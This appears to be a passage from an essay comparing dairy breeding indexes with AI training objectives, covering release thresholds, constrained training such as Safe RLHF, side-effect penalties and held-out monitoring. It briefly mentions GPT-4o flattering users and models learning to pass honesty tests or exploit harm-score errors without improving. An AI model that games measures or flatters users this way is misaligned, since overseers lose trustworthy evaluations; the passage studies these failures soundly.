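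Pass marks, which set a minimum for each trait, work better than an index when harm rises sharply below some level. In an index, a large enough benefit can offset any harm, so a drug with excellent average results could score highest even if it killed a few patients. Pass marks are also easier to explain and enforce, and they don't require people to agree on how much one trait is worth relative to another.

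Technology companies call such limits guardrails. A team may want more clicks, for example, but block any change that increases crashes or cancelled subscriptions. The usual rule blocks a change only if the test shows a statistically significant loss, which is weak protection. If the true loss is as large as the test's standard error, the typical size of a chance difference, about 74% of such changes will pass a one-sided test at the usual 5% threshold.

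A stricter rule would require the test to rule out any loss larger than a stated amount. This would protect users better, but small tests often cannot rule out such a loss, so the rule would block many harmless changes. Adding guardrails also makes false alarms more common. With 20 independent guardrails, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, 64% of harmless changes would trip at least one.

Guardrails on individual changes also don't limit their total harm. If 100 launches each reduce retention by 0.1%, every test may miss the drop, but together the launches will reduce retention by about 10%. The holdback that Zito and colleagues recommend can reveal this combined loss.

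AI developers can apply the same idea to a whole model by refusing to release it if it fails a safety or behaviour test, much as OpenAI promised after an update made GPT-4o flatter users. This rule protects only the traits that somebody tests.

Ruling out rare failures requires very large tests. If a model gives no dangerous answers to 300 independent prompts, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1% (at the usual 95% confidence level). Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 prompts without a failure. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of prompt tested.

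Repeated attempts also weaken a threshold. Suppose a model is slightly too dangerous to release and has a 10% chance of passing by luck. If the developer makes ten equally dangerous versions and tests each one, there is a 65% chance that at least one will pass. As with retrospective tests, the developer should count every attempt and confirm the result on new data.

### Limiting traits during training

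Developers apply a release threshold after training, but they can also build the limit into training so that the model learns to stay within it.

Suppose a risky answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for harm, while a safer one scores 0.6 and 0.1. The developer wants average harm to stay below 0.2. Training uses the score:

helpfulness − λ × harm

The software starts with λ at zero, so training favours the risky answer. While average harm is above the limit, λ rises. Once it passes 0.75, the safer answer scores higher and training begins to favour it. If harm falls well below the limit, λ falls. As in the restricted index, the limit determines λ, the weight given to the protected trait. Here, though, the software finds that weight by trial and error, because nobody has a table of correlations for the answers a model might learn to give.

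In 2023, Josef Dai and colleagues used this approach in Safe RLHF. They asked people to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, then trained a separate model to predict each. They reported that both improved over three rounds of training. A single rating would have hidden how the raters weighed one against the other.

Ted Moskovitz and colleagues applied constraints to a different problem in the same year. Their training score combined several component scores, each a useful guide to quality only up to a point. They looked for the level above which raising a component stopped improving the results, then used constraints to keep the component from exceeding that level during training. This worked better than a fixed weighted sum in their experiments with a small dialogue model. They also found that these levels depended on how the components were correlated, so a developer cannot safely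 find each one separately.

Finding the turning points requires an independent measure of quality for at least a sample of answers. The method reduces the harm from pushing a known score too far, but it can't detect a trait that is missing from both the score and the independent measure. Safe RLHF has a similar weakness, because the model can exploit errors in the harm score as well as the helpfulness score. Its limit on average harm also allows a few very harmful answers if the rest are harmless enough.

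### Penalising side effects that nobody has named

All the remedies described so far require somebody to name the trait that needs protecting. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers tried to avoid this requirement by penalising AI systems for unnecessary changes of any kind.

In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which penalizes a system for making states of the world unreachable. A state is reachable if the system could still bring it about. Breaking a vase makes every state with an intact vase unreachable, so the system loses points for breaking it even if its objective doesn't mention vases. It loses few points for moving the vase, because it can move it back.

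The penalty needs a baseline. If the baseline is the world as it was at the start, the system has a reason to stop people from changing anything. If it is the world as it would have been had the system never acted, the system may undo its own good work. For example, a system rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt could then put the vase back and let it break, because it would have broken without the rescue. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compared each action with doing nothing at that moment, which removes both incentives in their examples.

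Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced soon afterwards, penalizes an action for changing the system's ability to achieve a set of other goals, which can be random. A system that breaks things or blocks its own path usually becomes worse at some of these goals. The penalty also applies when an action makes the system better at them, which discourages it from gaining more power than the task needs.

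Turner and colleagues later tested the method in SafeLife, a game in which patterns of cells grow, move and die. With only one randomly generated extra goal, the system completed its tasks while disturbing its surroundings much less. This is encouraging because the researchers did not tell it which patterns to protect. But a game can be reset and replayed millions of times, so the system can learn what its actions do. A language model that gives someone bad advice has no comparable way to estimate what that person could have achieved otherwise.

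A general penalty also applies to good side effects as well as bad ones. It would discourage a medical system from ending a disease as well as from causing one, unless the developer had included the cure in the task. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, staying close to the starting point is one of the conditions that make an incomplete proxy safe to improve, so a penalty of this kind could help. The developer would still have to make it strong enough to prevent the harm, but not so strong that the system does nothing.

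### Watching a trait without rewarding it

A company can leave a trait out of the index on purpose, measure it regularly and investigate when it gets worse. This works best if nobody uses the measurement to choose among candidates.

Suppose a developer makes ten versions of a model that differ in honesty, and measures each with a test whose errors vary as much as honesty itself does. Because of the winner's curse, the version with the best result will have a measured honesty about 2.2 standard deviations above average but a true honesty only about 1.1 above. Picking that version still gets the developer a more honest model, but they need a second test to learn how honest it is.

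Training a model on an honesty test can do more damage, because the model may learn to pass the test without becoming more honest. A developer who wants to protect a trait and also detect its decline therefore needs at least two measures, one for improving the model and another kept out of training and selection. The second measure still loses some value each time the developer retrains the model after a bad result, because this selects for versions that pass. Regularly replacing its questions slows this loss.

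Breeders have an easier task, because a cow cannot learn what the records measure. They can add fertility to an index and still trust well-kept insemination records. But people can distort a measure without trying to cheat. Farmers did this to pregnancy rate when they began to wait longer before inseminating their cows.

The other weakness of only watching a trait is delay, since the cause may be years old by the time the trait has clearly declined. A breeder who notices a fall in fertility today cannot remove the genes from cows already in the herd, while a software company can often restore the previous version within a day. Watching alone therefore works better for changes that are easy to reverse.

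### Revising the index, and deciding what counts

An index also needs revision because prices and farms change. Between 2020 and 2024, the US price of milk protein used for cheese fell from $3.76 to $1.68 a pound, while the price of fat rose from $1.71 to $3.38, so the 2025 revision of net merit moved emphasis from protein to fat. USDA advises farmers buying semen to choose an index that suits the prices they expect in about five years, because a calf conceived today will not produce milk for some time.

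USDA has published ten versions of net merit, at intervals of one to six years. It reports the correlation between each version's ranking of bulls and the previous version's. The versions that added broad new groups of traits changed the ranking most, with correlations of 0.89 in 1994 and 0.93 in 2000. The 2025 version added no traits and had a correlation of 0.99. USDA still expects it to bring extra genetic progress worth $8 million a year, if all its changes are improvements and all breeders use it.

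Adding a trait can also have little effect. The 2018 version added resistance to six diseases, but its correlation with the previous version was 0.99. Together, the six still make up only about 2% of the index. Someone who judged the index by its list of traits would think health had become much more important in it, although the bulls it ranked highest were nearly the same.

If breeders revise an index's weights after every price change, they may select for protein in one generation and against it in the next, and lose much of the progress from both. Revising too rarely lets a side effect build up. A reasonable compromise is to review prices on a fixed schedule but revise the weights sooner if a monitored trait falls below an agreed level.

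The choice of traits depends on who takes part in the revision. According to The Bullvine's *Archive for Net Merit 2025*, USDA scientists drafted the 2025 version of Net Merit, then discussed it with the dairy industry and university experts. Two committees of the Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding reviewed it, one on methods and one representing producers, and the Council's board approved it in December 2024. This process gives the people who pay for the cows a lot of influence, but it has no obvious place for people whose main concern is the cows' welfare or for neighbours who live with the farm's pollution.

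Other countries include different traits in their indexes. Teagasc (2025) describes an Irish index that includes carbon as well as production, fertility and the cost of keeping the cow. American farmers can choose among four official versions of their index, and the Council's *Lifetime Merit Indexes* notes that most breed associations publish their own. Farmers who disagree with the national weights can therefore use different ones, but every index is still limited to traits that somebody decided to record.

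Publishing a forecast for every trait, including those with no weight, makes such disagreements easier to settle. A farmer who sees only the weights in net merit would expect fertility to improve. The forecast shows that pregnancy rate will hardly change, so the farmer can decide whether that is good enough.
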